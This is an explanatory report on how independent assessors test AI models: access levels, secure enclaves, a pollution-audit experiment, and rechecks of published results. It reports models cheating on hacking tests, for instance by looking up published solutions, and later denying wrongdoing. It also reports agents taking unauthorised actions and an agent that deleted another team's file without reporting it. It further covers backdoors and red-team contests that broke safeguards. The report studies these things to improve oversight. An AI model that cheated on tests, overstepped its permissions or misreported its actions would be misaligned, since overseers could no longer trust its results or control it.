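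A change of mission can put political pressure on an assessor. When the US Commerce Department replaced its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Abdu and Jacobs note, it called the new centre "pro-innovation, pro-science". They add that the government's AI Action Plan aims to use American influence in international standard-setting bodies. The centre has since changed its name again, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. None of this proves that the centre has softened a result, but it means testers may have to report a serious flaw in an American model to officials who want American models to succeed abroad.

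Other governments face similar conflicts. Singapore promotes its testing industry and also accredits the testers, and Shanghai's industry commission helped guide the city's testing platform. A foreign company might reasonably ask whether these bodies would treat its chatbot the same as a local competitor's. They could publish pass rates for domestic and foreign products, although a difference might reflect quality rather than bias.

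The state's aims can also be part of the test. A Chinese laboratory with no ties to the developer still has to check for incitement to subvert state power if it uses GB/T 45654. Even if the laboratory is strict, competent and free of commercial pressure, a foreign newspaper can learn little from a pass about whether the chatbot discusses Chinese politics honestly.

Governments can keep more information secret than private assessors can, often for good reasons. But a government may also want to use a model's hacking abilities itself, which gives it another motive for secrecy. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart while the White House withholds both the framework and the test details.

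Using a private tester can reduce the government's control over testing, but it may return that control to the developer. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which the American institute could create tests and independent organisations would run them. Developers could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the institute. This choice might encourage cautious companies to take part, but it also lets them withhold bad results from the government.

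Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on the government's expertise and speed. They propose a non-profit overseer whose standards would need final government approval. Officials would then have some influence over what counts as a good audit without being involved in individual verdicts.

Joint testing by several governments is another possible check, because one government would find it harder to bury a result that the others also had. This works only if the other institutes can run the tests themselves and publish what they find. Kenya helped write the July 2025 tests, but nothing in the public record gives it the right to run them again.

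## How much must an outside assessor be able to see?

Even an independent assessor can miss a serious flaw if they can only type questions into a model and read its answers. How much more access they need depends on what they want to establish. A tester can find out how often the pharmacy chatbot gives a wrong dose by asking it many questions, but to rule out a hidden backdoor they would have to look inside the model.

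### What each kind of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Model access has three levels.

Black-box access is limited to queries and outputs, but the developer can still offer more than ordinary customers get, such as the model's written reasoning, a version without safety training, or a switch that turns off the filters on questions and answers. If the customers' version refuses to explain how to make a poison, the assessor can't tell whether the model is capable of explaining it. Testing a version that doesn't refuse can show whether it is.

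Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's workings, including log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot answers "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 attempts. An assessor would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer, but could read its probability from a single query if the developer disclosed the log-probabilities. They are less useful for long answers, because a model can word the same bad advice in many ways. Grey-box access also lets the assessor train the model further on their own data, which can reveal abilities that prompting alone does not.

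White-box access lets the assessor view and change the signals inside the model. The assessor can use it to design better attacks and to look for internal patterns that accompany lying. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model, so the evidence for its value comes from models that anyone can download.

Information helps an assessor decide where to look. Training records suggest what a model may have learned, and full transcripts of the developer's own tests can reveal whether a low score reflects a real limit or a half-hearted attempt. A summary is much weaker evidence. When METR evaluated GPT-5, for example, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, and METR had to take that attestation on trust. Interviews can cover what nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a test, but staff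 may be guarded, so the assessor should compare their answers with the records.

An assessor needs time and computing power to use all of this. In a week they can mostly run existing tests, while in a month they can write new ones for the model being assessed and repeat any tests that failed for technical reasons.

### The three Access Levels

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It doesn't define the term, but it describes three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level for each.

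| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Outline of the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | AL1, plus log-probabilities, further training and the filters' responses | AL1, plus internal test methods and more detailed settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
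| AL3 | AL2, plus internal signals and direct access to the filters | AL2, plus detailed training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The researchers suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach today. This mapping is their own reading of the Code, and they warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply. The levels describe only what an assessor can use, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far to trust a whole audit.

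Evaluators have often had less access than the lowest level provides. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. Their AL1 and AL2 access levels have the same minimum time, so a report should state the number of days as well as the level.

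### Does more access give better answers?

An assessor with deeper access has more ways to find dangerous abilities, so they should miss fewer of them. They should also raise fewer false alarms, because they can repeat a surprising result and check whether it depends on a tool or setting that customers won't have.

The argument that deeper access reduces missed dangers is stronger than the argument that it reduces false alarms. Charnock and colleagues support the first with experiments on open models, in which attacks on the models' internal signals exposed abilities that ordinary questions had missed. They support the second mostly with reasoning, and deeper access could also cause false alarms. For example, an assessor who retrains a model may bring out a danger that no customer could reach, and then overstate the risk of the product as sold.

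*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests how much access helps with particular tasks. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they could use, and how much of a model they could access.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than seeing deeper into the model. In the second, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different one. Access to the model's internals was decisive. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one hidden layer, a stage of processing inside the model, made the crucial difference, and seeing more layers added little. When the lies were of a kind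 the auditor hadn't trained on, seeing deeper into the model sometimes didn't help, but a larger auditing network still did.

These results suggest that an assessor who can't see inside a model can sometimes compensate with more queries. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical that one form of access can replace another, and note that backdoors, for example, are very hard to find from outside. They can both be right, since estimating an average is a different problem from finding a hidden flaw. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier model.

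Goyal and colleagues also cite a contest in which a team with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. The contest is closer to a real audit, but it can't show whether the first team succeeded because of the weights or the data.

### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to develop it and can remove its safeguards. Access to log-probabilities is more limited, but researchers have used it to work out details of a model's size and design. An assessor who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another, and the assessor's records of successful attacks are sensitive too.

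*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) tries to sort these risks. The three wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, from AI developers, evaluation groups, government and cybersecurity. Google supported the project.

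The framework has seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login details
- access that stays open after the work ends

A matrix rates each risk as low, medium or high for seven types of access, ranging from sending queries to accessing the computers that run the model. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could plant a flaw that affects every later user. Queries are among the safest, but someone who collects enough of a model's answers can still use them to train a copy.

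The RUSI paper responds to developers by proposing that they match protection to the risk instead of refusing access. An assessor would see only what the task requires, through an account that expires automatically. Developers could give access to weights in an environment that blocks copying. Contracts would require assessors to destroy data afterwards and to report dangerous abilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours. Hurel and colleagues also want the field to agree on common terms, share standards for secure access, and update the ratings as real incidents come to light.

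These are sensible precautions, and many are already routine in cybersecurity. The ratings are less certain, because they rest on expert judgement and few of the paper's examples involve evaluators. In the closest example, from February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the model's weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. That case supports strict control of weights, but it offers little evidence about assessors who never receive a copy. The framework also leaves out testing by government regulators, so some public services would have to adapt it.

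The paper itself shows the need for common terms. It borrows the Access Levels but puts the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. A contract that promises "AL1 access" could therefore either include or exclude them.

### When the developer can see the test

Some of the RUSI controls create a problem for the assessor. A developer that reviews query patterns may catch someone trying to copy its model, but it also sees the assessor's secret questions. None of the seven categories covers this risk.

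*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* defines the conflict precisely. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator requires. Let P_E and R_M be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

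The evaluator may need to see the model's internal signals, which the owner wants to hide. The owner may want proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the simplest proof is a log of the evaluator's questions.

An assessor may need to hide its testing method, as well as its questions, from the developer. Volkswagen's software recognised official emissions tests from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself.

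Developers can promise not to store an assessor's queries, but the assessor can't easily check. When the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private ones. Assessors have little power to insist on privacy, because a developer that dislikes their terms can withdraw from a voluntary evaluation.

Letting the developer see the evaluators' methods may make testing more effective. After an early evaluation by the group now called METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. The mutual privacy paper suggests that developers could instead give evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators would then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but that seems acceptable when the test is meant to check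 the developer's claims.

One solution is a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the questions. It needs no new technology, but both sides have to trust it, and the developer has to give up some control. NIST's testbed already works somewhat like this, and other public testing services could take on the role.

### Secure enclaves and their limits

A secure enclave replaces some of that trust with hardware. It is a sealed-off environment on a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and the developer and the assessor can each check that it matches the program they agreed on. Once both have approved the code, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the assessor sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave then runs the test and releases only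 the agreed results.

Each side may also want to hide parts of its code. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes allowing this if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

They used an enclave for AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and for a separate test that used secret questions from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in the local context. An earlier trial in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the British institute, used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The newer tests show that two organisations will trust the method with secret material.

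The setup still required trust. Google's code included proprietary parts that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI accepted the setup without being able to inspect everything. An enclave's protection also depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user. That is a bigger assumption here than usual, because Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test.

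Scale is another problem. The Gemini test ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many working together. *Double Blind Evals* cites a computing overhead of less than 5 percent and describes legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), however, describes running large models entirely inside enclaves as impractical because of memory limits and slower performance.

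Speed and cost depend heavily on the type of hardware. For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on ordinary processors, which forced them to use a small, compressed model. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model, running on a graphics processor outside an enclave, produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. They expected a version on suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, don't require trust in a chip maker, but Schnabl and colleagues report that the proofs are orders of magnitude slower.

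The prototype also addresses the problem of a developer submitting a safe model for testing and selling another. Each answer to a customer comes with signed evidence that it came from the audited model. The Gemini tests did not cover answers to customers, and they gave the assessors no view inside the model. An enclave used this way therefore protects a black-box test without making it more thorough.

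### A query-only platform and an embedded audit

A public platform that only sends queries can test many products cheaply and in the same way. A dangerous answer is solid evidence of a flaw, whatever the assessor couldn't see, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety, especially when flaws may be hidden. Suppose a backdoor opens when a user types a certain sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion possible sequences, so a platform that tried a million at random would have a one in a million chance of finding the backdoor.

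*AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, while white-box methods often can. But a thorough white-box search through hundreds of billions of internal values takes a lot of computation.

In an embedded audit, assessors work inside the company, or remotely with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluations have tested a version of the model, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Without that access, it is hard to judge whether the company's safeguards work, including those on models it uses only internally.

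| What the assessor wants to know | Query-only platform | Embedded audit with broad access |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this version give bad answers? | Can estimate it well for the kinds of questions asked | Can estimate it, but usually at greater cost |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Will probably miss it | Has a better chance, but no guarantee |
| Do customers get the tested version? | Can check only by testing the public service | Can check release records |
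| Did the developer's own tests find a problem? | Can't tell | Can read the results and question staff |
| Do staff follow the safety procedures? | Can't tell | Can compare interviews with logs |

Assessors who work on site don't always get broad access. In the six-day inquiry into OpenAI's escaped agents, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They saw records that no public platform would get, but they could not query the main model involved, as a paying customer can with an ordinary model.

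Embedded audits are also hard to offer widely, because few people have the skills to do them. It makes more sense to reserve them for the most capable models and for claims that assessors can't settle by querying a model.

A public service could still ask small companies for more than their systems' answers. The pharmacy chatbot's maker can probably provide the system prompt, a version with the maker's own filters switched off, and a log of complaints, none of which requires assessors to work on its premises. If it rents the underlying model from another company, it can't show anyone the model's internals, and the service would need that company's cooperation to examine them.

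## Does outside assessment find more than self-assessment?

Independence and deep access cost money, so a developer may reasonably ask what an outside assessor would find that its own staff would miss. The best experiment on outside assessors took place in Indian factories. The evidence for AI consists of surveys of published reports, a few small trials, and cases where someone rechecked a result.

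### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, some of the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission an outside environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Normally the plant chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested whether a different arrangement would make the audit reports more honest.

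Under the existing rules, audit teams had to requalify every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably inventing some of their readings.

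The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly picked 233 for a new system and left the other 240 on the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
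- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants combined.

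| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that actually broke a limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80 percent. The old auditors also chose to report numbers that would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent in the rechecks.

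In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings within the limit were 18 percentage points less common under the new one. The same firms reported more honestly when the plant couldn't choose or pay them and somebody might check their work, so the result isn't explained by better auditors signing up for the new system.

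Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from a research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of all readings roughly halves the estimate, though the researchers had reasons to believe the extreme readings were genuine.

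The plants had good reason to care about an honest report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of them, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. Most public bodies that test AI have no comparable power, so more honest reports on chatbots might not make the chatbots safer unless customers acted on the reports.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the spot checks. According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted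 random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice.

All 473 plants were supposed to have an outside auditor, so the experiment compares two kinds of outside assessment and doesn't test self-assessment. Its main lesson for someone buying the pharmacy chatbot is that an outside report may be worth little if the chatbot's maker chose and paid the tester.

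AI also differs in what assessors can measure. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it with the same equipment. A public service could check a chatbot tester in much the same way if the tester only had to count clean answers to 1,000 set questions and the maker kept the tested version available. But if a second team finds a new attack on the chatbot, the first team may have tested honestly and not thought of it. Both fields share one difficulty, since plants knew the audit dates and could run more cleanly on those days, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

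### What developers and outsiders publish about AI

The largest comparison in AI covers what developers and outside assessors publish, which may differ from what they find. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It scored the detail on each of seven topics from 0 to 3, giving 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result that readers could properly understand.

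Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The table shows the average scores of four large developers' release reports.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
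| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The gap between developers and third parties comes partly from how the researchers collected their sources. They found outside papers by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was almost certain to describe its bias tests in detail. A developer's report covers a whole model, and it scored zero on every topic it left out. The scores also measure how fully a source describes a test, not how good the test was, so a developer could run an excellent privacy test and still score zero if it kept the results to itself.

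The trend is more telling because it compares developers' reports with earlier ones. Their average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, although the first figure covers only four models. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

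These interviews suggest that some developers know more than they publish. Outsiders can therefore be useful even when they find nothing new to the developer, because they may publish what the developer wouldn't. But outsiders have little information on some topics. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties added almost nothing because developers hold the records. In such cases, requiring developers to disclose this information would help more than another outside test.

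Outside researchers also prefer famous models. Models from American developers got the most attention, followed by Chinese ones. The study covered general models, not the products built on them, so the pharmacy chatbot's maker has no reason from it to expect that academics will test its product for free.

### Audits of whole systems

A good model can still be part of a bad product. For example, a pharmacy chatbot might interpret every question correctly but look up the dose in an out-of-date database. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched for audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together, or how the system fits in with its users and other systems. They kept 58 of the 4,259 documents they collected in late 2024.

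About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed a method without applying an existing one. Nearly three-quarters used internal auditing. Fewer than 5 percent, or at most two documents, referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities. Some measured less than they claimed, including a paper described as an audit of systems for diagnosing melanoma that measured only the accuracy of the models inside them.

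It is therefore impossible to pool these audits and calculate whether outsiders find more. So many may be internal partly because the developer's staff already have access to the data and the model. The review is less informative about commercial practice in 2026, since it covers mostly academic work and its search ended before many of today's certification schemes began.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried out a more complete procedure on real organisations. An assessor interviews people involved with a system, from managers to users, and collects its data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the project on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", based on both how the team worked and what it produced.

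The first trial was at a large private firm that had built a tool for tagging business documents. Four employees said managers had pushed for the project partly to show that the company was doing something with AI. The intended users had little say, and one employee said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The second trial was at a public agency testing a system to help allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed there, a user of the system, wanted to know how the model's decisions affected people but had no way to find out.

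A test of the model alone would probably have missed these problems. But the firm had already shut down the document tool, so at least some of its staff presumably knew what had gone wrong. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so much of the procedure went untested. They also did not ask an internal reviewer to do the same assessment for comparison.

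The team found six experts through its own contacts and their referrals. After a ten-minute presentation, the experts mostly judged the procedure sound, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The project's funders included NIST and the accounting firm PwC, whose Singapore business is one of the AI Verify Foundation's accredited testers. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory.

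New York City requires audits of hiring tools, which should have produced a much larger public record than researchers found. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it gives them a lot of discretion to decide whether their software is covered.

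Nearly all the published audits reported that the tool selected disadvantaged groups at more than 80 percent of the rate of the most favoured group, a common rule of thumb for acceptable results. An employer with a worse result could avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't apply, so the published audits can't show how often auditors find bias.

### Rechecking a result

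Rechecking a specific result can be more informative than a survey. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves its success by finding a hidden piece of text. According to Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, Anthropic reported pass rates close to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating. Kouremetis, writing for the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 of these tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs.

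With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average. All but one of them cheated, for example by looking up published solutions online, and 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1 percent.

The models' cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and four cheated more when given an anti-cheating instruction.

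This shows that a pass rate can be misleading if nobody has looked for cheating. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's figure was wrong, because Kouremetis did not recheck Anthropic's own runs, and Opus 4.6 may have solved its tasks without cheating. Anthropic had the records of its runs and could have done the same check itself, so the case is better evidence for reading transcripts than for hiring outsiders. Dreadnode sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

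Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cyber tests. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI used a language model to check the full record of each run and compared its verdicts with cases that people had identified. All five leading models tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

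In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported another British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. These are serious findings from a competent outsider. They go beyond self-assessment only if the developers had not already seen the same behaviour in their own tests, which is hard to know because developers don't publish everything they see.

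Sometimes the developer has a fuller answer than outside assessors. In the Hugging Face inquiry, only OpenAI looked into why its agents had cheated, because the agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded that question. Insiders may be especially useful for explaining a problem, because the explanation is often in training records that outsiders don't have.

### Do outside assessors agree with one another?

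If two competent testers examined the pharmacy chatbot and one found ten times as many violations as the other, a hospital would learn more about the testers than about the chatbot. Estimates of cheating on Cybench differ by more than a factor of ten. The figures in the table all come from Kouremetis, who cites the two earlier ones.

| Assessor | What the percentage measures | Cheating found |
|---|---|---|
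| NIST | Share of all logs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat study | Share of successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis | Share of passes, with ordinary instructions | 37.1% |

Part of the difference comes from the rates having different denominators. If 41.5 percent of runs pass and 37.1 percent of those involve cheating, then cheated passes make up about 15 percent of all runs, which is still around 50 times NIST's figure. The assessors also tested different sets of models, and a model without internet access can't search for published solutions. The remaining gap may come from how thoroughly each assessor looked for cheating.

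NIST found its cases by reviewing tests it had run for other purposes, so outside testers can also miss cheating the first time. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but it warns that its software may have missed others. AISI also treats its figures as lower bounds. A low cheating rate from any assessor could therefore mean that the model rarely cheated or that the assessor missed cases.

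The joint tests by the international network of government institutes were meant mainly to improve testing methods, rather than to measure agreement. In the part of the July 2025 exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models worked as agents in nine languages and two other models judged them. People then graded the agents' behaviour and could refer to the judging models' verdicts as they did so.

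Seeing the software's verdicts probably made people more likely to agree with them, so agreement between people and software may look higher in this exercise than it would if they had graded separately. If only one team grades each language, the exercise is also a poor test of whether institutes agree with one another. A high failure rate in Kiswahili could then mean that the model is worse in Kiswahili or that the Kenyan team is stricter. To tell which, at least two teams would have to grade the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts.

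The Gujarat experiment is more encouraging. Auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the rechecks under the old system, but the difference was only about 0.09 under the new one. Individual readings may have differed by more, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Still, two outside teams nearly agreed on average when they used the same method and neither gained from leniency. AI assessors often lack a shared method, and some of the experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed expected differences in professional judgement to cause errors even with a detailed written procedure.

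### A private tester's public comparison

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Each developer can choose its own tests, so a customer often can't compare two models from their makers' reports. The security start-up Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes the tests, keeps the questions private so they stay out of training data, and publishes the results for each model.

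*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then didn't report it.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. The gap between Astra and Fable could therefore come from a single scenario, but the gap between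 either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash must come from many.

This comparison is useful to a company choosing a model for an agent, and it would be hard to assemble from developers' own reports. It doesn't show that any developer's own results were wrong. The pharmacy chatbot's maker would still need to test the finished product.

Gray Swan also runs public contests to find new attacks, and contestants don't know which model they are attacking. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of the contestants, about a quarter, succeeded. If the pharmacy chatbot's maker hired one outsider who found nothing, the chatbot could still be vulnerable. The number and skill of the attackers may matter as much as who employs them.

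Gray Swan is a business with its own interests in AI security. Gray Swan (2025) describes a contest it ran with the British institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. The tracker's changelog for 2 December 2026 mentions results for a "Gray Swan Cygnet" version of the Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model, which suggests that the company has scored its own product on its own test. The same entry mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, but not what Meta contributed.

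None of this means the rankings are biased, but outsiders can't easily check whether they favour anyone, because the questions are private. Gray Swan has a policy on independence, but customers should still find out whether any of the ranked developers pay the company before relying on small differences between them.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares what the developer's staff and outside assessors find in the same AI system under controlled conditions, so it is hard to separate the effect of independence from the effects of extra time, different skills or a second look.

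Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's staff find and repair 30 flaws before launch, and an outside tester then finds 12 more. The outsider has added something, but the staff might have found some of the 12 with another two weeks of work, and the outsider might have missed some of the original 30. If the staff knew about any of the 12 and had decided not to report them, the outsider contributed honesty about those flaws, which a count wouldn't show.

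Kim and colleagues write that properly assessing how well their procedure works would take a randomised study over several years. The study would have to track whether organisations act on the findings and whether their systems improve, compared with other approaches or existing practice. The Gujarat researchers did something similar with the help of a regulator that could assign auditors to plants. AI developers can usually refuse to take part, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.
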